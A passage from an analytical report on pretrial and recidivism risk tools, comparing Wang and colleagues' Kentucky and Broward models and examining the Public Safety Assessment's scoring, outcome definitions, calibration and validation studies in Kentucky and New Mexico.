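The Broward data cover the 1,954 of ProPublica's 11,757 pretrial defendants for whom the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) could also be calculated. The PSA is a publicly documented set of pretrial scores that Kentucky has used since 2013. The Kentucky data come from pretrial interviews and court records up to June 2018, with one record for each of 250,778 defendants. A criminology journal published the study in 2023, when the newest Kentucky records were about five years old.

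### Base rates from 0.7% to 45.5%

In Broward, a person has the outcome if any new charge of the relevant type falls within the window. In Kentucky, the charge must also have ended in a conviction, though the verdict can come after the window ends.

| Outcome | Kentucky, six months | Kentucky, two years | Broward, six months | Broward, two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 5.7% | 20.4% | 21.8% | 45.5% |
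| Violent | 0.7% | 3.4% | 8.4% | 21.0% |
| Drug | 2.0% | 8.7% | 4.0% | 9.3% |
| Property | 0.9% | 3.9% | 5.0% | 9.0% |
| Felony | 2.4% | 9.6% | 8.9% | 17.6% |
| Misdemeanour | 3.9% | 15.6% | 12.5% | 27.2% |

In Kentucky, the most common outcome is 29 times as common as the rarest, among the same quarter of a million people. Over two years, 20.4% of defendants had a new conviction of any kind. The felony and misdemeanour conviction rates add up to 25.2%, so at least 4.8% of defendants had both kinds.

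The mix of crimes also differs. Over two years, violent charges in Broward were more than twice as common as drug charges, while in Kentucky drug convictions were more than twice as common as violent ones. Some of this difference comes from which crimes count as violent. Wang and colleagues classified Broward's charges by Florida statute number and found that 21.0% of their sample had a new violent charge within two years. ProPublica used the FBI's definition of violent crime and found 11% in a larger sample from the same county and years. The samples differ, but a longer list of violent offences probably explains much of the gap.

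The two places also differ in how risk changes over time. If a group's risk stayed constant, Kentucky's 5.7% over six months would grow to 20.9% over two years, almost exactly the figure in the table. Broward's 21.8% would grow to 63%, but the actual figure is 45.5%, because nearly half of the people with a new charge got it in the first six months. This early concentration is usual, and the prisoners released in 2008 showed it too.

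Kentucky's flat pattern may come from how the researchers built the sample. According to their appendix, they set a cutoff date two years before the latest charge in the data and started follow-up at each person's last charge before that date, the "current charge." If the cutoff was June 2016 and prosecutors charged a woman in January 2015 and again that April, her follow-up would start in April. The January charge would become part of her history, and the April charge would never count as an outcome. Such a rule would remove many quick repeats and lower the six-month rates more than the two-year rates. Wang and colleagues do not discuss this effect, and their description could be read in other ways. In Broward, follow-up starts with the charge that led to the COMPAS screening, even if others followed soon after.

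### The argument for a fixed window

Although the length of the case is the obvious follow-up window for a bail decision, Wang and colleagues did not use it because cases vary too much in length. The average pretrial period in Kentucky was 109 days, but some lasted three or four years. If the window ended with the case, two people with the same tendency to reoffend could have different outcomes only because one lived in a county with slow courts. With a fixed window, they get the same score.

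Other Kentucky data support the concern. *The Hidden Costs of Pretrial Detention Revisited* (2022), a report funded by the philanthropy that also backed the PSA, counted new arrests during pretrial release, however long that lasted. In its regression, people who spent longer on release had more rearrests. By this measure, a state could lower its pretrial rearrest rate by holding trials sooner, even if nobody's behaviour changed from month to month.

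The researchers chose six months to approximate the pretrial period. They added two years because more people have the outcome over a longer follow-up, and models learn better from more balanced data. They also argue that the longer window does little harm, because AUC depends only on how a score ranks people, and someone likely to reoffend within two years should also rank high for shorter periods.

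The order may well stay the same over the pretrial period, but the probabilities don't. Six months is about 1.7 times Kentucky's average pretrial period of 109 days, and two years is nearly seven times. A few very long cases pull the average up, so the typical case is probably shorter. If the risk is spread evenly, a 5.7% chance of a new conviction within six months is a 3.4% chance within 109 days. A judge who took the two-year figure of 20.4% as the pretrial risk would overestimate it by a factor of six. Bao and colleagues raised the same objection to the Broward data. Fixing the window doesn't remove the problem, but it makes the size of the error easier to work out because the reader knows exactly how long the window is.

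The follow-up window also includes time that some people spent in jail. Wang and colleagues began the window at release for people sent to prison for the current charge, and on the charge date for everyone else. Someone who spent five months in jail awaiting trial, and was then acquitted, had only one month of freedom in the six-month window. *The Hidden Costs of Pretrial Detention Revisited* classes about a quarter of Kentucky cases as detained. If judges tend to detain the people most likely to reoffend, some of the riskiest defendants will have no new charge mainly because they were locked up. ProPublica counted people as not reoffending only if they had spent two years outside jail and prison, which avoided this problem at least for that group.

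### Any charge in Florida, a conviction in Kentucky

Wang and colleagues preferred to predict convictions because of due process, the principle that the state should not penalise people without a fair finding of guilt. A model trained on every new charge may learn whom the police tend to arrest, and its scores may penalise people for crimes they did not commit. For the same reason, the Kentucky models count only convicted charges in a person's criminal record.

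The researchers could not do this in Broward, where they had no information on how later charges ended. They also mention sample size, because limiting the data to charges that led to conviction would have cut 1,954 records to 1,297. But changing the outcome from a charge to a conviction would only reclassify some people, not remove them, so the drop must come from applying the limit to other charges too, perhaps the current one.

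The base-rate table is not a reliable measure of how many charges end in conviction. If the label were the only difference, Kentucky's rate divided by Broward's would be the share of newly charged people whom a court convicted. Over two years, that share would be a plausible 45% for general recidivism, but 94% for drug crimes and 16% for violent crimes. It is hard to believe that courts convict nearly all drug defendants but only one in six people charged with violence. The implied drug figure would also rise from 50% over six months to 94% over two years. Some rise with a longer window is normal, as with the prisoners released in 2012, but this one is too steep to come from the longer window alone.

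Kentucky's arrest and charge rates allow a rough check on how much of its gap with Broward comes from counting convictions. *The Hidden Costs of Pretrial Detention Revisited* found that police rearrested 10.4% of people on pretrial release before Kentucky adopted the PSA and 13.4% afterwards. The Kentucky Center for Economic Policy's *Disparate Justice* found that 89% of people released before trial in 2018 had no new charges, so 11% did. These rates are about twice the 5.7% of Wang's defendants who had a new conviction within six months, even though the average pretrial period is shorter than six months. Counting arrests or charges instead of convictions therefore seems to raise Kentucky's rate a great deal, but the rate is still well below Broward's 21.8%.

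The check is rough because the populations differ: the arrest and charge figures cover only people whom judges released, while the conviction figures cover everyone who had a risk assessment. The totals in *The Hidden Costs of Pretrial Detention Revisited* also come to 1,490,546 cases, one more than the number of pretrial interviews in the raw files that Wang and colleagues received. The report therefore seems to count bookings, so a person arrested six times would appear six times. Repeat arrestees count for more than they would in a dataset with one record per person, which raises the rate.

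Broward is also a single, racially diverse county in Florida, while the Kentucky data combine 120 counties, each with its own police and prosecutors, in a state that is almost 88% white. Wang and colleagues warn readers not to compare a model's performance in one place with its performance in the other. Court delays could also lower Kentucky's rates. The researchers dated each conviction by the date of the charge, so a slow verdict still counts if it arrives before the records end. But a charge still undecided at that point looks the same as one that never led to a conviction.

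Labels based on returning to prison combine even more choices. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) examines RisCanvi, a tool used by prisons in Catalonia. Its algorithm predicts whether a person will commit a crime less than five years after release and return to prison to serve a sentence for it. As in Kentucky, the window applies to the date of the crime that led to the conviction. But someone who is convicted and only fined counts as a reoffender in Kentucky and not in Catalonia.

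Kentucky's court files record how each charge ended, so Wang and colleagues could have measured the effect of the label directly by building both outcomes for the same defendants and comparing base rates and models. They write that they left other choices in the data processing to future studies.

### How well the models rank people

The researchers split the data into five parts, fitted each model on four and calculated its AUC on the fifth. They repeated this until each part had served as the test, then averaged the five AUCs. The table gives those averages for the explainable boosting machine (EBM), which was the best of the simple models on most outcomes. An EBM adds up a separate curve for each fact about a person and a few terms for pairs of facts.

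| Outcome | Kentucky, six months | Kentucky, two years | Broward, six months | Broward, two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 0.773 | 0.751 | 0.622 | 0.664 |
| Violent | 0.843 | 0.777 | 0.680 | 0.673 |
| Drug | 0.793 | 0.740 | 0.672 | 0.685 |
| Property | 0.850 | 0.798 | 0.725 | 0.736 |
| Felony | 0.820 | 0.776 | 0.606 | 0.655 |
| Misdemeanour | 0.757 | 0.735 | 0.608 | 0.636 |

In Kentucky the EBM ranks people better on the six-month outcome for every type of crime, by 0.022 to 0.066, and the other eight kinds of model show the same pattern. In Broward the EBM does slightly better at six months on violence and slightly worse on the other five outcomes. Most of the Broward differences are no larger than the variation between test parts, so neither window has a clear advantage there.

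According to the paper's closing discussion, however, six-month models generally do better, possibly because treatment programmes have more time to change people's behaviour over two years. The paper's summary of results limits this advantage to Kentucky, so the treatment explanation would need a reason why the same thing did not happen in Florida. The rule that picks each Kentucky defendant's last charge before the cutoff could also contribute to the Kentucky result, since it changes who has a six-month outcome.

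Small numbers alone may explain why Broward shows so little. Only about 78 of its 1,954 people had a new drug charge within six months, or roughly 16 in each test part, and an AUC based on so few cases varies a lot by chance. In Kentucky, even the rarest outcome, a violent conviction within six months, happened to about 1,750 people.

The PSA allows a cleaner comparison of the windows because its points are the same for each one. In Kentucky, its AUC for general recidivism was nearly the same over six months (0.718) as over two years (0.711), but for violence it was higher over six months (0.794 against 0.743). So the shorter window's advantage comes partly from the outcome itself, at least for violent crime, and partly from letting a model learn a separate formula for each window. In Broward, the PSA did worse over six months than over two years for general recidivism (0.577 against 0.605)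 and better for violence (0.675 against 0.649), again with wide variation.

Even with a high AUC, most flags for a rare outcome can be wrong, as they were for the COMPAS violence score. The AUC of 0.843 for violent convictions within six months is among the highest in the table. A tool that flagged 55% of the people with that outcome and 10% of the others would have roughly that AUC. Among 10,000 Kentucky defendants, 70 would have the outcome. The tool would correctly flag about 39 of them, along with 993 people without it, so fewer than one flag in 25 would be correct.

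AUC also measures only how well a model predicts the recorded event. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, argue that if the recorded outcome is biased, errors measured against it do not reliably show how much worse a tool performs when it is made fairer. Using COMPAS data, they contend that a fairness constraint can make a tool better at predicting violent crime. By the same reasoning, Wang's AUCs of 0.75 against convictions and 0.66 against charges do not show that the model predicting convictions is better at finding people who commit crimes.

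### Models trained in one place and tested in the other

Agencies often adopt a risk score developed elsewhere. Wang and colleagues tested what this costs by training models in each place and applying them in the other, using only the facts that both datasets record. The table gives AUCs for the EBM on the two-year outcomes. (The figures for local models differ slightly from the earlier ones because these models use fewer facts.)

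| Outcome | Tested in Broward, trained there | Tested in Broward, trained in Kentucky | Tested in Kentucky, trained there | Tested in Kentucky, trained in Broward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 0.663 | 0.612 | 0.750 | 0.704 |
| Violent | 0.675 | 0.640 | 0.776 | 0.720 |
| Drug | 0.690 | 0.629 | 0.737 | 0.656 |
| Property | 0.738 | 0.665 | 0.797 | 0.687 |
| Felony | 0.656 | 0.623 | 0.775 | 0.725 |
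| Misdemeanour | 0.633 | 0.571 | 0.733 | 0.669 |

The imported EBM does worse than the local one on every outcome. For two-year general recidivism, the loss in AUC across all nine kinds of model ranges from 0.034 to 0.060 when models trained in Kentucky are tested in Broward, and from 0.046 to 0.120 when models trained in Broward are tested in Kentucky. Some losses on single crime types are much larger. A linear model trained on Broward's property charges had an AUC of 0.556 in Kentucky, barely better than guessing, while the version trained in Kentucky reached 0.784.

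*Promises and pitfalls of artificial intelligence for legal applications* (2024) calls this problem distribution shift, meaning that a model does badly on people unlike those in its training data. The paper gives the PSA as an example, since the tool's developers trained it on 1.5 million cases from across the United States.

Wang and colleagues suspect that age is part of the cause. In Broward, the chance of a new charge is highest between 18 and 29 and falls after that. In Kentucky, the chance of a new conviction peaks in the early to mid thirties. Nearly all their short point tables for Broward include an age item. The paper states that none of the Kentucky tables do, but its appendix shows age in two of them, those for violent and felony convictions over two years. Some of the difference between the two places could come from counting charges in one and convictions in the other. If prosecutors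 more often steer young defendants into treatment or drop their cases, a count of convictions will miss more young people than a count of charges, and the peak will move to a later age.

A Broward model is trained on about 1,560 people and a Kentucky model on some 200,000, so a Broward model would probably rank Kentucky defendants worse than a local model even if the two places were identical. The Kentucky models had far more data than the Broward models and still ranked Broward defendants worse, which is stronger evidence that something differs between the places. The difference could be in the people, the courts, the label, or the way each dataset counts prior offences, because the experiment changes all of these at once.

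Oddly, the EBM trained in Broward had a higher AUC for general recidivism in Kentucky (0.704) than in Broward (0.663), and its AUCs for violence and felonies were also higher in Kentucky. An agency that imported the score and checked only its local AUC, without training a local model for comparison, might conclude that the score worked very well.

The researchers recommend building models from local data and updating them regularly, and they report that their Kentucky models beat the nationally trained PSA. The evidence for this advantage is mixed. For two-year general recidivism, the Kentucky EBM has a higher AUC than the PSA (0.751 against 0.711), but the study's short point table, also trained in Kentucky, reaches only 0.708. Over six months, the point table beats the PSA by about 0.02. Most of the EBM's lead over the PSA therefore seems to come from its more flexible form, and a smaller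 part from local training. DeMichele, Baumgartner and colleagues (2020), in *Public safety assessment*, tested the PSA on 164,597 Kentucky cases and judged its accuracy to be in line with accepted standards, but they too call for local studies.

### Two point tables with one formula

Those short tables come from RiskSLIM, a method that searches for a small set of whole-number points and a formula that turns the total into a probability. For two-year general recidivism, the Florida and Kentucky tables each have three items worth one point apiece.

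| Broward: one point each | Kentucky: one point each |
|---|---|
| Aged 31 or under at the current charge | At least 2 prior arrests |
| At least 4 prior misdemeanour charges | At least 3 prior arrests |
| A charge within the last three years | At least 5 prior arrests |

The Kentucky items build on each other, so a person with three or four prior arrests has 2 points and a person with five or more has 3. Both tables use the same formula:

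probability = 1/(1 + exp(2 − points))

With 3 points, exp(2 − 3) is about 0.37, and 1/1.37 is 73%. The same formula gives 12% for 0 points, 27% for 1 and 50% for 2.

In Broward, 73% is the estimated chance of a new charge within two years, whether or not it leads to a conviction. In Kentucky, it is the estimated chance of a new charge within two years that ends in a conviction. Kentucky's 73% therefore means a higher risk of being charged again, because it leaves out charges that end without a conviction.

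The inputs differ in the same way as the outcomes. In Broward every charge counts, while the Kentucky table counts only arrests that led to a conviction. A 28-year-old man whom police have arrested five times for misdemeanours, most recently last year, has 3 points in both places if every arrest led to a conviction. If prosecutors had dropped four of the five cases, he would still have 3 points in Broward but 0 in Kentucky, where his estimate would fall from 73% to 12%.

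The formula is the same in both places, but the point totals must be spread very differently. If the estimates are right on average, they must average about 20% in Kentucky, so at least two in five defendants there have 0 points. In Broward they must average about 45%, so at least two in five have 2 or 3 points. A judge who sees one defendant at a time can't tell this from the tables.

RiskSLIM fits each outcome separately, and the results do not always agree. The Kentucky table for violent convictions over two years gives one point each for being male, being 27 or under, having at least two prior arrests, having a prior violent charge and having served time. Its formula uses 6 in place of 2, so a man with all five points has an estimated chance of 27%. If he has exactly two prior arrests, the general table also gives him 27%. Together, the tables imply that any new conviction he gets will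 be for violence, which is unlikely. With so few points, all whole numbers, individual estimates can't be very exact.

### What AUC misses when the window changes

AUC stays the same under any change to the scores that keeps people in the same order, such as dividing every estimate by four or squaring it. A developer could therefore label two-year risk estimates "risk within six months" and get the same AUC as a model with correctly scaled estimates, provided both models put people in the same order.

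The estimates would be far too high. In Kentucky, the two-year model's average estimate should be close to 20.4%, but only 5.7% of defendants had a new conviction within six months. A calibration chart, which plots the share of people with the outcome at each score, would make the error obvious because the whole curve would be far below the estimates.

The point tables show roughly how large the change is for one person. The Kentucky table for general recidivism over six months gives one point for at least two prior arrests, one for at least four and one for having been charged while another case was pending. Its formula uses 4 where the two-year formula uses 2. Someone with five prior arrests and no such pending case gets 2 points, which means a 12% chance of a new conviction within six months, compared with 73% in the two-year table. If the chance stayed at 12% every six months, it would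 reach only about 40% over two years, so at least one of the tables is probably far off for people with long records.

The order of defendants can also change with the window, which weakens the claim that a two-year ranking will serve for shorter periods. The six-month table for violence drops sex and age and uses prior violent charges, prior arrests, prior felonies, whether the current charge is violent, and whether the person was charged while another case was pending. A 25-year-old man with no record has 2 points in the two-year table and 0 in the six-month table. A 40-year-old woman arrested for assault while another case was pending, with no other record, has 0 points in the two-year table and 2 in the six-month table. Their order therefore reverses, though all four risk estimates are below 2%.

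Wang and colleagues checked calibration as part of a fairness test in Kentucky, but their check would not catch a wrong follow-up window. It tested only whether the scores were calibrated between groups and whether the observed rate rose with the score. A model that overstated everyone's risk fourfold could pass both tests. They note that standard calibration also requires the estimate to match the observed rate, and explain that a score that rises steadily with risk can always be rescaled to do so. That is true, but the rescaling has to be done with data for the right window.

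They ran the fairness test for race and sex on the two-year general and violent outcomes, using the EBM, the RiskSLIM table and the PSA. They did not run it on the Broward data, because splitting 1,954 people by race, sex and score left groups too small for reliable results. Even in Kentucky, people who were neither Black nor white made up only about 2.5% of the data, and for general recidivism every model had a lower AUC for them than for Black or white defendants.

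Calibration varied with the outcome being predicted. For general recidivism, both the EBM and RiskSLIM met the two calibration criteria for Black and white defendants and for men and women. The PSA met them only at lower scores, possibly because few people had scores of 12 or 13. For violent recidivism, RiskSLIM met both criteria, but the EBM had irregular calibration curves and failed both. Wang and colleagues do not explain this failure, but the base rate was 3.4%, so few people can have had a high estimated risk, and small numbers make calibration curves jagged. The EBM's AUC for violent recidivism was almost the same for Black defendants (0.775) as for white defendants (0.770), so an audit that compared only AUCs would have missed the calibration failure.

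## The Public Safety Assessment: three outcomes before trial

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) was built to predict missed hearings and new arrests while a case is still open, but Wang and colleagues tested it against Kentucky convictions over six months and two years. The Laura and John Arnold Foundation, now called Arnold Ventures, paid for the tool, and in July 2013 Kentucky became the first jurisdiction to use it. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research (APPR) publishes the tool's documentation.

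APPR's *Public Safety Assessment Scoring Manual* (2022) defines three outcomes. Failure to appear means missing a hearing before the case is decided, if the court responds with a warrant, a summons or something similar. A new criminal arrest is any arrest during pretrial release for an offence that can carry jail or prison, including a citation with no time in custody. A new violent criminal arrest is an arrest for an offence that allegedly happened during the release and is on a local list of violent crimes.

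The foundation's *Risk Factors and Formula* (2016) called the second outcome "new criminal activity" and described it as the chance that someone would commit a new crime. By 2020 the name had become "new criminal arrest", which is more accurate. Utah Courts' *Public Safety Assessment Risk Factor and Outcome Definitions* (2018) used the old name but counted only arrests, and only if the alleged offence happened during the release. The 2022 manual applies that timing condition only to violent arrests, so on a literal reading an arrest for a burglary allegedly committed before the release would count as a new criminal arrest.

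### Three scores from nine facts

Staff score the PSA from court and criminal records, without an interview. The table shows the points listed in *Public Safety Assessment: How It Works* (2020).

| Fact about the defendant | Failure to appear | New arrest | New violent arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 22 or under at arrest | – | 2 | – |
| Current charge is violent | – | – | 2 |
| Current charge is violent and aged 20 or under | – | – | 1 |
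| Another charge pending at the time | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Any prior conviction | 1 | – | 1 |
| Prior misdemeanour conviction | – | 1 | – |
| Prior felony conviction | – | 1 | – |
| Prior violent convictions | – | 1 for one or two, 2 for more | 1 for one or two, 2 for more |
| Missed hearings in the past two years | 2 for one, 4 for more | 1 for one, 2 for more | – |
| Missed hearing longer ago | 1 | – | – |
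| Past sentence of 14 days or more in jail or prison | – | 2 | – |
| Maximum | 7 | 13 | 7 |

The tool converts the first two totals to scales from 1 to 6. For violence, the judge sees only whether the person has a flag, which requires at least 4 points.

Suppose police arrest a 19-year-old man for assault while he is awaiting trial for shoplifting. He has no convictions and has never missed a hearing. On the failure-to-appear scale, he gets 1 point for the pending charge, which converts to a score of 2. On the new-arrest scale, he gets 2 points for his age and 3 for the pending charge, and the total of 5 converts to a score of 4. For violence, he gets 2 points for the assault charge, 1 for being under 21 and 1 for the pending charge, and the total of 4 is enough for the flag.

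On the same day, police arrest a 45-year-old woman for theft. She has one old misdemeanour conviction. She missed two hearings last year and one five years ago. Her 6 points for failure to appear give her a score of 5, and her 3 points for new arrest give her a score of 3. She has 1 point for violence and no flag. She ranks above him on missing court and below him on both kinds of arrest, so which of them is the higher risk depends on the outcome the judge cares about.

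The man gets a violence flag even though he has no convictions. If prosecutors reduce the assault to a charge not on the violent list, staff have to rescore that part of the tool, which lowers his points from 4 to 1 and removes the flag.

He scores higher than the woman on new arrests only because of the 2 points for age. Without them, both would have 3 points. In Kentucky, DeMichele and colleagues found a correlation of 0.000 between being under 23 and having a new arrest. This fits what Wang and colleagues found, also in Kentucky, where the chance of a new conviction peaked among people in their thirties. The age item may still help in combination with the others, because young people have had less time to build up a record.

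### A window as long as the case

The PSA's follow-up window runs from the defendant's release from jail until the court resolves the case, so its length varies. This suits the bail decision, because a bail order lasts for the same period. It also avoids the main objection to ProPublica's two-year count for COMPAS, that it included arrests made long after the case had ended.

The drawback is the one that led Wang and colleagues to prefer a fixed window: the court's speed becomes part of the outcome. In New Mexico, by the count of Severson, Ferguson and Goldberg (2025), in *Scaling Pretrial Risk Assessment*, released felony defendants spent an average of 114 days free before their cases closed, and 20% of the sample had a new arrest or charge. Suppose the same courts took twice as long and the defendants' behaviour stayed the same. About 80% would get through the first 114 days without an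 arrest, and 80% of those would get through the next 114. That leaves 64%, so the measured rate would rise from 20% to 36%. (The real increase would probably be smaller, because new arrests tend to come early, as they did in Broward.)

The PSA's points don't account for how fast a court works, so the same score must mean a higher chance of arrest in a slow court than in a fast one. The same is probably true of missed hearings, since a longer case usually has more hearings to miss.

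The follow-up window closes when the case ends, and APPR lets each jurisdiction decide whether that happens at the plea or verdict, or at sentencing. If a woman pleads guilty in May, is arrested in June and is sentenced in July, the arrest falls inside the window only where the case ends at sentencing.

The length of the window can also make a score look more accurate than it is. If people with high scores tend to have more complicated cases, they spend longer on release and have more time to be arrested. Severson and colleagues therefore adjusted for days on release, along with supervision, age, sex and differences between courts. In their unadjusted figures, each extra point on the new-arrest scale lowers the odds of avoiding a new arrest by about a third (calculated from the rates at scores 1 and 6). After the adjustment, each point lowers them by 16%, so the score still predicts new arrests,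 but much less steeply. It is unclear how much of the change comes from time on release, because the model adjusts for all these factors at once.

### Who decides what counts as violent

APPR defines a violent offence as one in which a person causes or tries to cause physical injury through force or violence against another person. Local officials must decide which offences in the state's criminal code fit that definition. Their list determines both the outcome being predicted and some of the points, so if a state adds a crime to it, more defendants get the flag and more of their later arrests count as violent.

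The Arizona Supreme Court's *Adoption of Violent Offense List and Amendment to the Public Safety Assessment* (2020) describes how Arizona adopted its list of violent offences. Officials in each county commented on a draft, and the Arnold foundation approved the result. Later, prosecutors at the Pima County Attorney's Office asked for more offences. After a meeting about which ones fitted the foundation's definition, the state added "unlawful mutilation" and "depositing explosives."

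Jurisdictions are supposed to apply the same definition of a violent offence everywhere. California's list, *Public Safety Assessment Tool (PSA) Violent Offense Flag* (2025), from the association of the state's chief probation officers (CPOC), forbids substituting a definition from state law or local policy. The lists still differ. California counts threatening a witness, rioting and intimidating voters. New Mexico Courts' *New Mexico Public Safety Assessment Risk Factor and Outcome Definitions* (2023) includes bribing or intimidating a witness and negligent arson, although APPR's manual advises that negligence offences usually don't count. New Jersey Courts' *Public Safety Assessment New Jersey Risk Factor Definitions* (2018) excludes threats and intimidation, except for stalking. So if police arrest a man on pretrial release for threatening a witness, the arrest counts as a new violent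 arrest in California and New Mexico but not in New Jersey.

Gaps in court records can also determine whether an offense counts as violent. In New Mexico, one form of aggravated burglary counts as violent and two do not. If the court file doesn't say which form it was, staff treat it as non-violent. They treat an assault as violent when the file doesn't specify the form.

### Results from Kentucky and New Mexico

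DeMichele and colleagues studied Kentucky cases booked between July 2013 and December 2014. Severson and colleagues published their study of New Mexico in December 2025. They received records of 53,268 cases, but jail data were so poor in most districts that they could test the scores on only 10,872 felony cases from two judicial districts.

| | Kentucky | New Mexico |
|---|---|---|
| Cases tested | 164,597 | 10,872 |
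| Base rate: failure to appear | 14.8% | 24.0% |
| Base rate: new arrest | 10.6% | 20.0% |
| Base rate: new violent arrest | 1.1% | 6.0% |
| AUC: failure to appear | 0.646 | 0.713 |
| AUC: new arrest | 0.650 | 0.678 |
| AUC: new violent arrest | 0.664 | 0.584 |
| Violent arrest among people with the flag | 3.0% | 12.7% |
| Violent arrest among people without it | 1.0% | 4.7% |

The New Mexico outcomes include new charges as well as arrests. Both studies count cases, so one person can appear several times.

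The violence score's AUCs in Kentucky and New Mexico measure different things, so New Mexico's much lower figure doesn't show that the score works worse there. For a yes-or-no flag, the AUC is 0.5 plus half the gap between the true and false positive rates. Kentucky had 1,826 violent arrests, 325 of them among people with the flag, which is a true positive rate of 18%. The false positive rate works out at about 6.5%, so the flag's AUC would be about 0.56. Kentucky's published AUC of 0.664 must therefore be for the underlying six-point scale, which judges don't see. Severson and colleagues tested the flag itself in New Mexico, where it did slightly better than in Kentucky, though it didn't do well in either state.

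In both places, people with the flag are about three times as likely to be arrested for a violent crime as people without it. But people without the flag accounted for 82% of violent arrests in Kentucky and a little over 70% in New Mexico.

On both scales, the share of people with the outcome rises steadily with the score in each state, but the same score corresponds to different shares. The table shows the share at each score.

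| Score | Failure to appear, Kentucky | Failure to appear, New Mexico | New arrest, Kentucky | New arrest, New Mexico |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.5% | 10.0% | 3.9% | 8.0% |
| 2 | 9.7% | 16.8% | 6.8% | 12.2% |
| 3 | 13.9% | 27.2% | 10.9% | 20.3% |
| 4 | 19.8% | 36.7% | 15.1% | 28.1% |
| 5 | 26.5% | 50.0% | 19.7% | 34.0% |
| 6 | 32.1% | 51.5% | 26.3% | 40.4% |

A score of 3 for new arrest in New Mexico meant about the same risk as a 5 in Kentucky. Much of the gap probably arises because New Mexico's sample contains only felony defendants.

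The Kentucky study also tested the scores by race, and the results depended on the outcome. Black and white defendants had almost the same rate of new arrest (11.1% and 10.7%), but Black defendants had a higher rate of missed hearings (17.0% against 14.3%) and nearly twice the rate of violent arrest (1.7% against 0.9%). At the lowest failure-to-appear score, 11.4% of Black defendants missed court, compared with 6.7% of white defendants, so the score understated Black defendants' risk relative to white defendants. Among defendants with a new-arrest score of 3, 8.9% of Black defendants and 11.4% of white defendants had a new arrest, so that score overstated Black defendants' relative risk. The two scores were therefore miscalibrated by race in opposite directions, even though they use some of the same facts.

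New Mexico couldn't repeat this test because race was missing for 64.6% of its cases. Severson and Ferguson's *A Revalidation Study of Bernalillo County's Public Safety Assessment* (2024) used better data on 22,387 felony cases from the state's largest county. The scores for missed hearings and new arrests worked about equally well across racial groups, but the violence flag worked poorly for Black defendants.

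### People who never had the chance

DeMichele and colleagues left out the 75,662 people Kentucky detained, 31.5% of the total, because people in jail have no pretrial outcome. The rates in the tables therefore describe only people whom judges released or who could pay for their release.

The missing outcomes of detained people could change the new-arrest rate a great deal. If none of them would have had a new arrest, the rate for all Kentucky defendants would have been 7.3% instead of 10.6%. If all of them would have, it would have been 38.8%. The records can't show where the true rate falls between 7.3% and 38.8%.

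The problem is worst at high scores, where judges have most reason to detain. Suppose 100 people have a score of 6, and 40 of them would have a new arrest if they were free. A judge detains 50. If the judge knows things that the score leaves out, such as a recent threat, and so detains 30 of those 40, then 10 of the 50 people released will have a new arrest. The measured rate is 20%, half the true rate, so the score looks weaker than it is. If the judge detains people at random, the measured rate stays at 40%.

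In *Failure to Appear and New Criminal Activity*, a study of Bernalillo County, Ferguson, De La Cerda and Guerin (2020) found that judges were more likely to grant a prosecutor's motion to detain when the PSA recommendation was more restrictive. But prosecutors' motions had no association with missed hearings or new crimes. That suggests prosecutors were not much better than chance at identifying who would miss a hearing or commit a new crime, although the outcomes cover only people who were released, so the hardest cases may be missing here as well.

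Analysts can also mistakenly count detained people as successes. The New Mexico study describes its sample as people released before trial, but its summary table lists only 83.4% as released. If the sample includes the others with no recorded failures, then among people who were free, the rate of new arrests was 24% rather than 20%, and the rate of missed hearings was 29% rather than 24%.

Partial detention causes a smaller version of the same problem, because a person is counted as released in the Kentucky data even if he left jail the day before his case closed. New Mexico's researchers excluded cases that ended fewer than three days after release, which removes the most extreme examples.

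### Flight, danger and what the scores measure

Kentucky's 2011 law requires a tool that measures flight risk and the threat to public safety, the two usual grounds for pretrial detention. The PSA predicts an outcome related to each, but neither outcome is a close match.

Failure to appear covers much more than flight. In New Mexico a quarter of felony defendants missed a hearing, and it is unlikely that all of them fled. Under the manual, past missed hearings add points with little regard for the reason. A missed hearing counts even if the defendant tells staff she was in hospital that day, because staff may use only official records. It also counts if there is no record that she received the summons. It does not count if she was confirmed to be in jail, or if the court cancelled the warrant on the same day.

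Under the counting rules, staff also record two missed hearings if a man has two cases before the same judge at the same hour and doesn't come. With nothing else on his record, he gets 4 points and a score of 4, instead of the 2 points and score of 3 he would get if he had only one case.

Whether a missed hearing counts as a failure to appear also depends on the judge. If the judge reschedules the hearing without issuing a warrant or a summons, the absence doesn't count, though it would under a stricter judge. Utah's 2018 definition required an arrest warrant, while New Jersey accepts a notice when scoring past failures.

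New arrests are no better a measure of danger. About one in ten of the 17,512 new arrests in Kentucky was for a violent offence, compared with about three in ten in New Mexico. The rest could be for drugs, theft or a traffic offence punishable by jail. The violence flag is closer to the legal ground for detention, but most people who have it are not arrested for violence. If Kentucky's judges had also detained all the flagged people they released, they would have jailed about 33 people for each violent arrest they prevented.

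Each jurisdiction has a matrix that combines the failure-to-appear and new-arrest scores into a recommendation. DeMichele and colleagues describe recommendations that range from release without conditions, through levels of supervision, to no release. Two scores that mostly predict missed court dates and non-violent arrests can therefore move a defendant towards detention.

APPR answers these points only indirectly. Its *About the Public Safety Assessment* presents the scores as one piece of information among several that can help a judge decide what conditions, if any, would help someone attend court and stay out of trouble. Under the manual, staff can mention the hospital explanation to the judge. APPR's *PSA Research Summary* (2021) takes the aims of the pretrial stage to be court appearance and community safety, and treats safety as a low chance of any rearrest.

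This is a reasonable defence of using the scores to guide help and supervision. A missed hearing delays a case whatever the reason for it, and a judge can respond to a high score by ordering a reminder service. It is a weak defence of using them to justify detention, which legally depends on the reason for the absence and the type of crime. APPR leaves the choice between these uses to the local matrix and the judge.

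Severson and colleagues recommend that New Mexico's courts give judges the estimated probability of each outcome along with the score, and tell them how uncertain each estimate is. Based on the Kentucky figures, a judge who saw a violence flag would also see an estimated 3% chance of a violent arrest.

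## PATTERN: general and violent risk in US federal prisons

US federal prisons also score people for both general and violent recidivism, but after conviction, to help decide how soon a prisoner can leave. The First Step Act, which Congress passed in December 2018, offers prisoners credits towards early release and ties some of those credits to a risk score. Consultants for the National Institute of Justice, the Department of Justice's research agency, built the score, which is called the Prisoner Assessment Tool Targeting Estimated Risk and Needs (PATTERN).

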